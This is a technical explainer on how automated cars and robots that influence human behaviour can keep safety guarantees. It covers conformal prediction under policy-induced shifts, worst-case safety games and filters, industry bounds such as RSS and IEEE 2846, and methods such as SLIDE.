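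The person being influenced also bears part of the risk. When a car blocks a fast driver to get them to change lanes, that driver has to find a gap and may be too angry to look properly. Sagheb and colleagues warn that people could drive more aggressively if cars repeatedly merge in front of them. Other drivers may also be at risk, since a driver who brakes for the car forces the driver behind to brake. In Lazar and colleagues' work, each car considers its effect on only one human driver and treats everyone else's actions as fixed, because the calculation would otherwise be too demanding.

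### What influence does to a safety proof

A car that relies on influencing other drivers needs a different kind of environment assumption in its safety proof. Suppose it merges 10 m ahead of a driver who is travelling 5 m/s faster, and then holds its speed. If the driver brakes at 5 m/s², they close 2.5 m while slowing to the car's speed, which leaves 7.5 m, or 1.5 s, in which to react. If they do not brake at all, they hit the car after 2 s. The proof therefore has to assume that the driver will brake at 5 m/s² or harder within 1.5 s. A distracted driver who keeps going at the same speed violates this assumption, but would have posed no danger if the car had merged behind them.

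The planner may also need people to yield very reliably. In the merging example, if the car would crash whenever the driver kept going, edging in would be better than merging behind only if fewer than about 1 driver in 35 kept going. The basic form of the nested optimisation does not include this probability, because it predicts a single best response and plans as though that response were certain. Replanning gives the car a chance to retreat, but only if it detects the mistake in time.

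Optimisation makes errors in the human model more dangerous because the planner picks the plan with the highest predicted reward, which may be high only because the model overestimates how favourably people will respond. Suppose a planner compares 20 equally good manoeuvres, and its estimate of each one's reward has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. On average, it will overestimate the reward of the manoeuvre it picks by about 1.9. A model can therefore predict people accurately in ordinary traffic and still be badly wrong about how they will respond to the manoeuvres the planner chooses. Those manoeuvres, such as blocking two lanes at once, may also be rare in the recorded data.

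Sadigh's dissertation proposes a way to look for such failures before deployment. Engineers ask people about scenarios that a program generates, and use the answers to estimate the margin by which each person departs from the learned reward function. The program then searches for human actions within that margin that would lead to a collision. This tests the planner against a range of drivers instead of one. SLIDE, a later method, builds a similar precaution into the planning itself. But the margin describes people as they were when engineers questioned them, and if drivers later learn that the car backs off, their behaviour may move outside it.

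## Statistical guarantees when a new policy changes people's behaviour

After deployment, engineers can measure people's behaviour again and correct an outdated safety margin. But the new margin changes how the car drives, and people may respond to that too. Some recent methods try to keep a guarantee valid through repeated corrections. They build on conformal prediction, which sets the margin from past prediction errors.

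### Conformal prediction on a pedestrian's path

Suppose a program predicts where a pedestrian will be at each moment of the next five seconds. To measure its error, engineers record 99 walks and note the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions in each. They then take the 90th smallest of these 99 distances, say 1.2 m.

If the engineers draw a region with a radius of 1.2 m around the next predicted path, the pedestrian has at least a 90% chance of staying inside it for the whole five seconds. This is because, if the new walk is of the same kind as the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. In general, with N recorded walks and an allowed failure rate α, they take the score in place (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

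A car that must keep at least 0.8 m from people then plans a route that stays at least 0.8 + 1.2 = 2 m from every predicted position. The argument works for any predictor and any distribution of errors, because a poor predictor produces a larger radius.

It does require exchangeability, meaning that the recorded walks and the new one would be equally likely in any order. Independent walks from one unchanging distribution satisfy this. In an example from *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, people who crossed in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with people who cross in front of an accelerating one. If a third of people now stray by more than 1.2 m, the region contains only 67% of walks, and another thousand recordings of people crossing in front of the slow car would not reveal this.

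One response is adaptive conformal prediction, which widens the radius after a miss and narrows it after a success. It still works when behaviour changes, but it guarantees only the average miss rate over a long period. The car's predictions could miss far too often for a week, and the guarantee would still hold if the car was too cautious later.

### The radius changes the behaviour it has to cover

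The radius affects the car's policy, which affects how people walk, which in turn affects the correct radius. Suppose people walk calmly past a car that keeps its distance but hurry or step aside when it comes close. For illustration, let the radius that covers 90% of walks be 1.7 − 0.25r metres when the car plans with radius r.

With r = 2.0 m, the engineers find that 1.2 m would be enough and switch to it. The car now passes closer, people become less predictable, and 90% coverage requires 1.4 m. The engineers measure again and switch to 1.4 m, but then 1.35 m would be enough. The radius eventually settles at 1.36 m, after alternating between too large and too small.

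If people react five times as strongly, the radius needed for 90% coverage might be 3.7 − 1.25r metres, where r is the radius in use. Starting from 2.0 m, the same procedure would have the engineers switch to 1.2 m, then 2.2 m, 0.95 m and 2.5 m, with each change larger than the last. Measuring more walks at each step would not prevent this.

### Stable and optimal policies

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. A traffic forecast, for example, affects which roads drivers take. The paper's main tool is a distribution map, D, which maps each predictive model to the distribution of outcomes that results from using it. For a car, D(policy) is the distribution of people's behaviour under that policy. A policy-induced shift occurs when a car changes from policy A to policy B and D(A) differs from D(B).

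A policy is stable if it is the best response to the behaviour it causes, so measuring that behaviour again gives no reason to change the policy. In the first illustration, the policy with a radius of 1.36 m is stable. An optimal policy gives the best results after people react to it, but it may not be stable.

Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. Suppose a forecast of 0.5 + θ makes the chance 0.7 + 0.2θ. A forecaster who starts at 0.5 sees 70% heads and changes the forecast to 0.70. The chance then rises to 74%, and repeated updates settle at 0.75, where the forecast is correct. But the forecast with the smallest average squared error is about 0.83. The coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time, so the forecast is too high, but its average error is smaller because the coin is more predictable.

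A car's planner that searched for an optimal policy might likewise push people towards predictable behaviour. The methods described below look for stable policies instead, but a stable policy can still be a bad one. For example, a car's policy may be stable even if the car crawls through town because pedestrians have learned to step out in front of it.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable point if the measure of error meets certain smoothness and curvature conditions and outcomes react weakly enough to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge, as in the second illustration.

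### Correcting the radius before people respond

The method in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* enlarges the radius in advance, by as much as people's reaction to the new policy could require. The engineers first run the current policy many times and measure q, the radius that covers the required share of walks under that policy. They also need two limits:

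- β limits how strongly people react. If none of the car's planned commands changes by more than d, no pedestrian's position changes by more than β × d.
- L limits how strongly the planner reacts. If the radius changes by 1 m, none of the planned commands changes by more than L.

Their product, κ = β × L, is the furthest that a 1 m change in the radius can move a pedestrian, in metres. If r is the current radius, the new radius r′ has to satisfy

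r′ ≥ q + κ × |r′ − r|

The new radius appears on both sides because a bigger change may provoke a bigger reaction. The smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr) / (1 + κ) if q is at most r

r′ = (q − κr) / (1 − κ) if q is greater than r

With κ = 0.25, a current radius of 2.0 m and a measured q of 1.2 m, the new radius is (1.2 + 0.5) / 1.25 = 1.36 m. The radius shrinks by 0.64 m, so people may stray by up to 0.25 × 0.64 = 0.16 m more than before. That raises q to at most 1.2 + 0.16 = 1.36 m, which equals the new radius. In the first illustration, 1.36 m is the stable radius, and the car reaches it in one step without using a radius that is too small.

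If the current radius is 1.0 m and q is 1.3 m, the new radius is (1.3 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 1.40 m. This 0.4 m increase allows for people straying by another 0.1 m.

A q above the current radius r can also be a warning. If the assumptions hold, r should already cover 90% of walks. The measured q can still be slightly higher because the method allows for sampling error. With 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, it uses roughly the 94th percentile of the scores instead of the 90th. But if q is far above r, people's behaviour has probably shifted more than κ allows or changed for some other reason.

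### Why κ has to be small

If κ were 1, widening the radius by 0.4 m could make people stray by another 0.4 m, and the radius might never be wide enough. The formula for a growing radius therefore requires κ to be below 1. The formula for a shrinking radius is safe for any κ, but a large κ allows only small reductions.

The proof that the radius converges requires κ to be below 1/3. Apart from measurement error, each update multiplies the distance between the radius and its stable value by at most 2κ / (1 + κ) when the radius shrinks and 2κ / (1 − κ) when it grows. The proof uses the larger factor for every update, and that factor is below 1 only if κ is below 1/3. For κ = 0.25, the factor is 0.67, so each update reduces the distance by at least a third.

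Measurement error prevents the radius from settling exactly at the stable value. If each measurement of q is off by at most C, the radius ends up within C / (1 − 3κ) of that value. This bound is 4C for κ = 0.25 and 10C for κ = 0.3.

The 1/3 threshold could be looser without measurement error, because a car that starts with too large a radius would use only the shrinking formula, whose factor is below 1 whenever κ is below 1.

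### Simulated pedestrians and quadcopters

The paper tests the method on a simulated car and pedestrian. The pedestrian walks at a constant velocity with a little random variation, and the car pushes them away more strongly the closer it gets. The predictor leaves out this push, so the radius has to account for it. The target is to cover 90% of walks, and there are 1,000 runs after each update.

With the correction, the radius fell from a cautious starting value and settled near 0.78, and coverage stayed at the target. A simpler rule also measured q after every update but didn't allow for people's reaction. Its coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius stopped changing. Two other rules measured q only once. Their radii stayed near 0.54, which let the car take a more efficient route, but coverage of the predicted region fell almost to zero.

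Coverage fell so steeply partly because all the simulated pedestrians react to the car in the same way. Their paths vary randomly by only about 0.11 in each direction after five seconds, so a radius that is too small by 0.24 misses nearly everyone. Real pedestrians differ more, so coverage would probably fall more gradually. The simulated pedestrians left the region largely because they moved away from the car, so lost coverage doesn't mean that the car hit them.

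In another simulation, a quadcopter flew among five others. The radius fell from 8 m to 3.8 m after one update and about 1.0 m after five, while under the rules that measured q only once it stayed at 1.3 m. The smaller radius let the quadcopter make more progress towards its goal. This test used κ = 0.6, which the convergence proof does not cover, but the radius still settled.

In the quadcopter test, every rule avoided all collisions, even the rules that ignored the shift. The researchers attribute this to the other quadcopters, which had trained together and learned to avoid collisions. The test shows that the correction can remove unnecessary caution, but provides no evidence that the correction prevents crashes.

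### Recalibrating until the radius stops changing

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit (2025) use a simpler method. They run the current policy, measure the errors, move the radius most of the way to the value those errors give, and repeat until it hardly changes. They prove that this converges if the product of two sensitivities is below 1. The first is how much the measured radius changes when behaviour changes, and the second is how much behaviour changes when the radius does.

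The safety guarantee applies only once the updates have brought the radius to its fixed point. A simulation with two vehicles started with no margin, and 42.5% of runs in that round ended in a collision. There were no collisions after the first update, but 6.5% of runs had one after the second. By the fourth, the figure was 0.5%. Engineers could accept these collisions in a simulator, but on a street the early rounds would put real people at risk.

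The experiments also show that a policy-induced shift can make a one-off calibration either too cautious or not cautious enough. With two vehicles, the other vehicle left the predicted region only 0.3% of the time, although the target allowed 15%. The region was so large that the vehicles sometimes got stuck. With three vehicles that all used such regions, the miss rate was 40.4%, although the target allowed only 10%.

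The vehicles' paths suggest why. With two vehicles, the other one had less need to swerve once the first kept a margin, and its average deviation from its route fell from 0.12 to 0.08. With three, each vehicle swerved to keep its own margin, and the average deviation of the others rose from 0.23 to 0.72. If engineers don't know which way people will react, they can't account for the reaction just by adding a margin in one direction.

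Recalibration brought the miss rate with three vehicles down to 11.0%, slightly above the target. When Binny and Dixit ran the procedure for longer, the radii began to change again, which they take as a sign that the fixed point is unstable. Retraining the predictor at each step worked better, with a miss rate of 7.1% and no collisions.

Vehicles can leave their predicted regions much more often than they collide. After the first update of the version with retraining, the three vehicles left the predicted regions 71% of the time, but only 5.8% of trajectories ended in a collision. A vehicle can leave the region on the side away from the car, and the other vehicle can also brake. Losing the coverage guarantee removes the proof of safety, but the actual danger has to be measured separately.

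### Correcting the margins of a whole team

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) also corrects for the shift in advance, but for teams of robots. The robots calculate their margins by exchanging messages with their neighbours, without a central computer. Coverage holds at a chosen confidence level after every update, so the guarantee does not depend on reaching a fixed point.

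Robots on the same mission affect one another, so their errors aren't independent. Cherenson and Panagou therefore combine these errors into a single score per mission for each type of robot. Likewise, thirty people who react to one car at one crossing provide much less information than thirty separate encounters.

In one simulation, teams of ground and aerial robots kept formation while avoiding obstacles. With the correction, the share of missions that met the error bounds stayed above the 90% target. Without it, the share fell below the target and more robots hit obstacles after the first update. Staying safe limits the size of each update, because the sensitivity coefficients were 9.4 and 10.3. With a coefficient of 9.4, an update can close at most about a tenth of the gap between the margin and the measured q.

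In another version, each robot corrected its own margin but ignored changes in the others' margins. For the aerial robots, coverage fell below the target after the fifth update. Two robotaxi companies on the same streets could have a similar problem. If one company changes its policy, pedestrians may behave differently around the other company's cars, and the second company's correction would not account for this.

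### Applying the methods to real people

None of these experiments involved people. In the car-pedestrian simulation, the researchers wrote the formula for the pedestrian's reaction. For one of their tasks, Cherenson and Panagou derived the sensitivity coefficients from the robots' controllers and limits on the errors, and all the simulated changes stayed within them, but nobody has an equivalent formula for real pedestrians.

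A theoretical bound on people's reactions can also be too loose to use. In *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, β can grow exponentially with the length of the plan because small differences at one moment may lead to larger ones later. A difference that grows by 5% per step is about 11 times larger after 50 steps and 17,000 times larger after 200. The paper therefore suggests estimating β and L by trying a range of radii and recording the largest observed change per metre. This lowers confidence in the guarantee somewhat, and it requires trying those radii around people before knowing which are safe.

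The estimate is easier to make in a simulator, where researchers can replay the same encounter with the same random events and change only the radius. On a street, the car meets each person once under one policy. Engineers can compare groups of people under different policies, which shows how the whole distribution shifts, but not how much the change in policy would have affected each person.

Abrupt changes in people's decisions cause a further problem. In the crossing game, a pedestrian steps out only once the chance that the car will yield passes a threshold. A tiny change in the car's policy can therefore change the pedestrian's position by several metres, and no reasonable β would cover it.

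Looking at the whole population helps only partly. Suppose 9.9% of people step out and end up 5 m from their predicted position, while everyone else stays within 0.5 m. The radius needed to cover 90% of walks is then 0.5 m. If the share who step out rises to 10.1%, that radius jumps to 5 m, although the average position moves by less than 1 cm. This violates Binny and Dixit's assumption that a small change in behaviour causes a small change in the measured radius. They consider the assumption mild, and it may be for vehicles that steer smoothly around each other.

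The methods that correct in advance also need a starting policy that is already safe. The usual suggestion is to begin with a very large radius. On a narrow street, there may be no route that keeps that far from everyone, so the car would have to wait. People may also learn from such a cautious start that the car always gives way, which would make it harder to reduce the radius later.

### People who keep learning under the same policy

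Perdomo and colleagues assume that the distribution map stays fixed, so the same model must produce the same distribution whenever it is deployed. The radius update relies on a similar assumption, since it treats behaviour as a response to the current policy. But people learn over weeks, as drivers did with partial automation, so their behaviour can change while the policy stays the same.

Suppose the engineers have just reduced the radius from 2.0 m to 1.36 m. At first a radius of 1.2 m would cover 90% of walks. As people get used to the car, this figure moves towards 1.5 m and closes a tenth of the remaining gap each week. After t weeks it is

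1.5 − 0.3 × 0.9^t

It is 1.30 m after four weeks and 1.37 m by the eighth, so the radius in use is now too small. The correction doesn't account for this increase, because it depends on the size of the policy change and the policy hasn't changed.

Slow learning also makes κ look smaller than it is. At the same rate, a four-week trial would show only 34% of people's eventual reaction. If the trial gave κ = 0.25, the long-run value would be about 0.73. An update that seemed well within the range the convergence proof covers would then be far outside it.

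A stateful version of the distribution map would include people's memory by making next week's behaviour depend on this week's behaviour as well as on the policy, as in the formula above. Engineers would need to know how fast people learn and where their behaviour will end up, and both may differ between a commuter who meets the car every day and a tourist who sees it once. They would also have to cover every stage between the old and new behaviour, since the largest radius may be needed partway through.

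### Staged release and repeated measurement

A company can reduce these problems by changing its cars in small steps. The allowance for people's reaction is proportional to the size of the change, so a small step requires little extra caution, and an error in κ matters less. After each step, the company should keep the policy fixed and measure q several times, because a single measurement soon after the release shows only people's first reaction. If q is still rising, the company should widen the radius instead of moving on to the next step.

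For comparison, the company can leave the old policy running in some similar neighbourhoods, although people travel between neighbourhoods and read the same news.

The number of cars using the new policy matters as well as the policy itself. When one car in twenty uses it, pedestrians may not notice any difference, or may not be able to tell which cars have changed. They may react quite differently when every car uses it. A measurement from a 5% release therefore doesn't establish the radius for a full release, even if the software is identical, so the company needs a new measurement at each stage.

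The amount of data needed depends on the target. At 90% coverage and 95% confidence, the radius update needs at least 150 runs, because with fewer the allowance for sampling error exceeds the 10% failure rate. For the 99.99% figure in the street example, the same formula would need about 150 million runs. The rule that Cherenson and Panagou use would need about 30,000, and at that sample size the radius equals the largest error in the sample. A fleet that makes a million passes a day could collect that many runs quickly, although repeated encounters with the same pedestrians are not independent. Waiting for people to finish learning would probably take much longer than collecting the data.

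Confidence also falls over many updates. If each of 20 updates has a 5% chance of being calibrated on an unlucky sample, the company should expect about one bad calibration. To be 95% confident in all 20, it could require 99.75% confidence in each. It should also decide in advance how many encounters to measure, because the guarantee for robot teams assumes a fixed number. Stopping as soon as the results look good would favour lucky samples. Cherenson and Panagou leave methods that allow a flexible stopping time to future work.

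Finally, the company needs to know whether it can safely return to the old policy. When no acceptable new margin exists, Cherenson and Panagou's method returns to the original cautious margin, which they assume is safe at every stage. That assumption may stop being true once people have adapted. Pedestrians who have learned to step out closer to the car could keep doing so for weeks after the company restores the old software. The company should therefore retest the old policy on people who have lived with the new one, before it needs the old policy in an emergency.

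## Worst-case guarantees for people who react

A worst-case guarantee covers a bounded set of permitted actions and does not depend on how likely people are to take any of them. It therefore still holds when people change their habits, as long as their actions stay inside the set.

### The safety game

Researchers model the problem as a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The robot plays against an imagined adversary who controls the person. The robot tries to maximize the smallest safety margin during the encounter, and the adversary tries to minimize it. Engineers do not expect real people to act like this adversary, but a robot that is safe against the most dangerous permitted actions is also safe against anyone who picks from the same set of actions.

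Let x be the current state, such as the positions and speeds of the robot and the person. Let g(x) be the current safety margin, which is negative in a collision. The value function V gives the smallest margin the robot can be sure of from x onwards:

V(x) = min { g(x), max over u_R of min over u_H of V(x′) }

Here u_R is the robot's action, u_H is the person's action, and x′ is the next state. This is a form of the Isaacs equation.

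Suppose the current margin is 4 m, and the table gives the value of the next state in metres.

| Robot's action | Person waits | Person steps out |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 3 | 1 |
| Keep going | 5 | −2 |

The worst outcome is 1 if the robot brakes and −2 if it keeps going. The robot therefore brakes, and V(x) is the smaller of 4 and 1, which is 1. If a planner instead relied on a prediction that the person would wait, the robot would keep going, with a predicted outcome of 5.

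In the equation, the person chooses after the robot, knowing the robot's choice. If V(x) is at least 0, the robot has an action that keeps the value at or above 0 whatever permitted action the person takes. The same is true at every later step, so the margin never becomes negative. This argument doesn't depend on the person's reasons, so it covers both a pedestrian who has never seen the car before and one who has learned that it always brakes.

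### How a safety filter uses the value

A robot with such a guarantee does not have to act defensively all the time. An ordinary planner can choose its actions, and a safety filter steps in only when necessary. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes a filter as a monitor that evaluates each proposed command and an intervention that replaces unsafe ones. The monitor calculates the worst-case value after the command. If this value is at least 0, or a slightly higher threshold chosen for safety, the robot carries out the command. Otherwise, the filter replaces the command with the action that has the best worst case. In the table, it would replace "keep going" with "brake". Filters based on control barrier functions instead look for the smallest change to the command that keeps the robot safe.

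The filter has to look ahead because an action can be harmless now and still make a later crash unavoidable. *Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a car that accelerates towards stopped traffic. The car hits nothing for a few seconds, but by then braking can no longer prevent a crash.

Researchers can calculate V exactly only for small problems. The standard method divides the possible states into a grid, and with 100 points for each of seven variables, the grid has 100 trillion points. For larger problems, they train a neural network to approximate V. The approximation can be wrong, so a robot that uses it has no formal guarantee until somebody verifies the result separately.

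### A pedestrian who starts running

Adaptation can still break the guarantee by making the assumed bounds wrong. The car from the street example travels at 10 m/s and needs 15 m to stop. It is 12 m from the spot where a pedestrian might cross, so it can no longer stop in time. To get clear, it has to travel 20 m (12 m to the spot, 5 m for its own length and 3 m to spare), which takes 2 s.

The pedestrian is standing 4 m from the car's path. If people move at no more than 1.5 m/s, this one can cover 3 m in 2 s and will not reach the path before the car is gone, so the filter lets the car continue. At 3 m/s, the pedestrian could cover 6 m in the same time and would be in the car's path after 1.3 s. By then, if the car had braked as soon as it could, it would be 0.4 m away and still moving at 5.8 m/s. If it kept going, the pedestrian would run into its side.

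A proof that assumes pedestrians move no faster than 1.5 m/s covers people who hesitate, turn back or step out on purpose to make the car stop, as long as they walk. It fails if people get into the habit of running across.

Real bounds can be nearly as tight. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a filter for a simulated car that is meant to guarantee safety "even under the worst possible behaviour of the pedestrians". Its pedestrians can move 1 m in each 0.5 s step, or 2 m/s, which is a brisk walk. The car never violated its safety requirement in the simulation, but the guarantee doesn't cover a jogger, who would move faster than the bound allows.

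### What counts as reasonably foreseeable

Nobody can drive through a city while assuming that people may do anything, so the industry has tried to agree on what a car may assume. Intel's Mobileye division proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). According to *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), there would be no accidents if all cars followed them. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that each rule makes the car act responsibly, while the safety proof assumes that other vehicles do too.

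*A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) lists the rules, which include not hitting anyone from behind, treating right of way as something given, not taken, and avoiding an accident whenever the car can do so without causing another. One rule is meant to prevent excessive caution, so that a car changing lanes should not wait forever for a perfect gap.

Some RSS assumptions are much easier for people to break than others. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 m/s, one behind the other. The rear car reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 50 m to stop. If the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², it needs at least 25 m to stop, so a gap of 25 m is enough. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the gap has to be 30 m. Braking at 10 m/s² is close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road, so even a driver who deliberately brakes hard in front of automated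 cars could hardly exceed it.

Right of way has no such physical limit. Drivers who find that automated cars always yield can take the right of way whenever they like, and the assumption that they act responsibly then fails. The car must still avoid a crash if it can. If it cannot, people can get hurt even though the car may have followed every rule and be blameless.

The listed rules include no procedure for revising what counts as responsible. *Algorithmic Ethics* treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as dependent on what a particular society accepts. Experience with automated cars could move that line, and somebody would have to notice and change the numbers.

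IEEE 2846, an engineering standard, sets out the minimum assumptions about other road users that designers of automated cars must consider. An overview of the standard, IEEE (2022), calls behaviour "reasonably foreseeable" if it is technically possible and occurs at a credible or measurable rate. For each driving scenario, the standard lists which properties need a limit. For a pedestrian crossing the road, these are speed, rate of turning and response time.

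The overview gives the limits only as symbols, such as v_max for speed, so engineers still have to find the numbers. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) obtained such numbers by applying the standard's method to the behaviour of road users. The numbers can vary widely between studies. In IEEE's own literature review, one study of crossings found an average walking speed of 1.5 m/s, and another recorded a jaywalker at 4.6 m/s. The highest figure in the table is 12.4 m/s, about the top speed of the world's fastest sprinters.

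The definition allows for adaptation, because if running across the road becomes common, it has a measurable rate and is therefore foreseeable. But a value already built into a car does not change when people's behaviour does. IEEE (2025) describes a companion guide, IEEE 3321, on how to choose and validate the values and how to update them "across the temporal evolution of a scenario". This refers to changes during a single encounter, such as a pedestrian turning towards the road. An amendment to the standard adds scenarios and road users.

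IEEE can revise its standards, and it makes a standard inactive if nobody has revised it within ten years, but drivers in the partial automation trials changed their behaviour within weeks. Neither the deadline nor the guide's scope requires anyone to check whether people have adapted to the cars. A regulator could add such a check by requiring companies to measure crossing speeds every few months on streets where their cars operate.

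### The cost of wide bounds

Engineers could avoid these problems by assuming that pedestrians move much faster. In the running example, the worst case is a car that has just passed the last point at which it can stop. It then needs 2.3 s to get clear, and driving at a different speed would not shorten this noticeably. A pedestrian moving at 1.5 m/s covers 3.5 m in that time, so the car can safely pass anyone further away. At 3 m/s the distance is 6.9 m, so on many streets the car would have to stop for everyone on the pavement.

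A narrower definition of harm would help. *Towards Responsible AI* treats a car near a pedestrian as unsafe only if the car is moving fast, so the car could pass slowly. But the trip would take a long time, and pedestrians could still stop the car completely, as in the freezing robot problem.

Wide bounds can also provide poor safety when a neural network has to approximate the value function. *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (Hu, 2026) reports 1,000 simulated encounters between a car and a person who deliberately acted as dangerously as possible. A filter that always guarded against every action the person could physically take kept the car safe in 77.7% of encounters, and the car completed its trip within ten seconds in only 37.6%.

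### SLIDE

A robot could use narrower bounds if it knew how a person would respond to its plans. *Robots that Learn to Safely Influence via Prediction-Informed Reach-Avoid Dynamic Games* (Pandya, Liu and Bajcsy, 2024) presents SLIDE, a method that combines predictions of these responses with the safety game. In the simulated task, a robot arm and a human arm reach for objects on a table that holds two mugs and two bottles. The simulated human wants a different type of object than the robot does, so if the robot reaches for a bottle, a human who was heading for the other bottle will usually switch to a mug and move out of the way.

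The robot uses a neural network to predict the human's next second of movement from the last second of both arms' movements and the robot's plan for the next two seconds. A different plan can therefore produce a different prediction. Each prediction consists of several possible behaviours, such as reaching for the red bottle or the yellow mug, with a probability for each.

The robot keeps every predicted behaviour whose probability is above a threshold, not just the most likely one, and within each behaviour it keeps every sufficiently likely action. The smallest and largest remaining actions set the bounds, and the adversary in the safety game may choose any action within them.

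The game's state includes the positions of the arms and the robot's belief, meaning the predicted behaviours and their probabilities. The positions and related measurements take up 24 of the state's 39 numbers, and the belief takes up the other 15. Including the belief lets the robot plan for what it will learn. For example, it can start towards a bottle, see whether the human gives way, and still have time to choose something else.

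The value function also requires the robot to reach one of the objects. SLIDE can therefore influence the person only where the robot could still avoid a collision and finish its task under every human action within the bounds. This requirement is stricter than that of the planners Sagheb and colleagues tested, which relied on a single predicted response.

Pandya and colleagues compared SLIDE with three other safety methods and an unprotected robot, running 1,000 trials of each. Robust-RA is based on the same kind of game but allows the human any physically possible action. Marginal-RA uses predictions that don't account for the robot's plan. The Safe Set Algorithm (SSA) is a simpler filter with hand-tuned settings.

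| Method | Collisions | Tasks completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 28.5% | 71.5% | 3.5 s |
| SSA | 19.1% | 52.3% | 8.9 s |
| Robust-RA | 1.4% | 97.0% | 2.6 s |
| Marginal-RA | 1.5% | 98.0% | 2.5 s |
| SLIDE | 1.9% | 98.1% | 1.9 s |

SLIDE was 24% faster than Marginal-RA. It had four more collisions in 1,000 trials, which could easily be chance. The comparison with SSA is less informative because SSA's hand-tuned settings sometimes required more force than the arm could produce. Robust-RA was surprisingly fast, averaging only 0.7 s slower than SLIDE, so assuming the worst caused only a modest delay in this task. The delay would probably be longer on a crowded street.

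SLIDE was faster because its bounds were narrower. On average, they covered about 8 of the 20 physically possible units, compared with about 12.5 for Marginal-RA. A person who adapts may therefore leave SLIDE's bounds with an ordinary arm movement.

Pandya and colleagues tested this with two kinds of human absent from the network's training data. A stubborn human, who never changed their choice, made almost no difference to the collision rate, which was 1.8% of trials. This is encouraging because people who learn that a robot backs off may well become stubborn. An adversarial human, who always went for whatever the robot seemed to want, doubled the collision rate to 3.8%. This human often acted against the pattern in the training data, and those actions fell outside the bounds.

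All of these humans were simulated, and each followed a fixed rule. SLIDE coped with some that differed from its model, but none changed over repeated encounters. Pandya and colleagues leave verifying the learned value function to future work, so the 39-dimensional version has no proof.

### From worst cases back to statistics

Hu's 2026 paper addresses verification. Its filter narrows the bounds according to what the robot believes about a person, for example whether they are walking or riding a Segway. In the 1,000 encounters described above, this filter kept the car safe in 94.3% and let it finish its trip in 99.8%. The opponent had learned to deceive the car by moving in ways that fitted both possibilities, which kept the car uncertain about which bounds to use.

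To verify the filter, Hu ran 20,000 simulated encounters, of which 438 ended in failure. The person left the inferred bounds in only 475 encounters, but 338 of those ended in failure, a rate of 71% compared with 0.5% in the rest. Most failures came from wrong bounds rather than errors in the learned value function.

Hu then trained a classifier to predict where the bounds would be unreliable and excluded those situations. Failures fell to 107 in 20,000, enough to certify a safety level of 99.21% with very high confidence. The car needs another plan for the excluded situations, such as using a more conservative filter or handing control to a human driver.

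This makes the filter's performance measurable, but the guarantee is statistical. It applies to encounters with the particular opponent used in verification, and it assumes that the filter's actions do not change the distribution of encounters. Hu acknowledges that the guarantee may fail if they do, and suggests combining the method with others that allow for such a change.

### Tests with people

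A few recent studies have tested such filters with real people, including drivers. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed the path of a wheeled robot in ten trials. The robot avoided them every time, and its filter intervened only while somebody was on a collision course. During encounters, its safety value briefly fell slightly below zero, meaning the robot had left the region its model classed as safe. Noisy sensors and slipping wheels may explain this, and training had included a 5 cm margin for such errors. Ten trials without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate as high as 26%, and they cannot show how pedestrians behave once they are used to the robot.

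*Safety with Agency* (2025) compared two safety filters with unassisted driving in a racing simulator with 83 people. The filters corrected the driver's own steering and braking, so the study covered people who use a filter, not people who encounter a filtered car on the road. In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), 30 people drove alongside a merging automated car in a simulator and rated their trust and comfort. Neither study tested whether people stay within the bounds assumed by a worst-case proof over months of encounters.

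### Widening the bounds during an encounter

A robot can also start with narrow bounds and widen them if a person does something unexpected. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) applies this approach to a small drone that flies around a walking person. The drone's model assumes that people take direct routes to known destinations, and a number β represents the drone's confidence in that model. When β is high, the drone predicts that the person will stay close to the direct route, and when β is 0, it treats every direction as equally likely.

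The drone updates β by Bayes' rule after each observation. Suppose it initially assigns equal probability to the model being good or poor. If the model is good, the person has a 90% chance of walking straight on and a 10% chance of turning aside. If the model is poor, each has a 50% chance. After the person turns once, the probability that the model is poor rises to 83%, and after a second turn to 96%. The drone now gives the person much more room. About six steps straight ahead would restore its confidence to the starting level.

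Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated the drone's flight around them. When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone had no information about, the drone with adjustable confidence generally kept further from them than drones with fixed high or low confidence, and it reached its goal sooner. But the recorded people could not respond to the simulated drone, and the human model also leaves out any reaction to it.

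Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, apply the idea to cars. In one case, an automated car approaches an intersection at 21 m/s while another driver begins an unexpected U-turn. The confidence check lets the car detect the danger 52 m before the stop line and stop comfortably. Without it, the car detects the danger at 10 m and crashes, because even its hardest braking needs 22 m to stop.

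The lowest confidence level was tuned by hand to work in two selected scenes that the prediction model handled badly. The widened bounds are also far from a worst case. At full confidence, the bounds include only the middle 7.5% of the model's predicted distribution for each control. At the lowest confidence, they are 5.8 times as wide but still cover only about 41% of the original distribution. The predicted region is less narrow than these figures suggest, because it allows for the driver holding the most extreme permitted control for the full three seconds. But a driver who swerves harder than the bounds permit can still leave the region.

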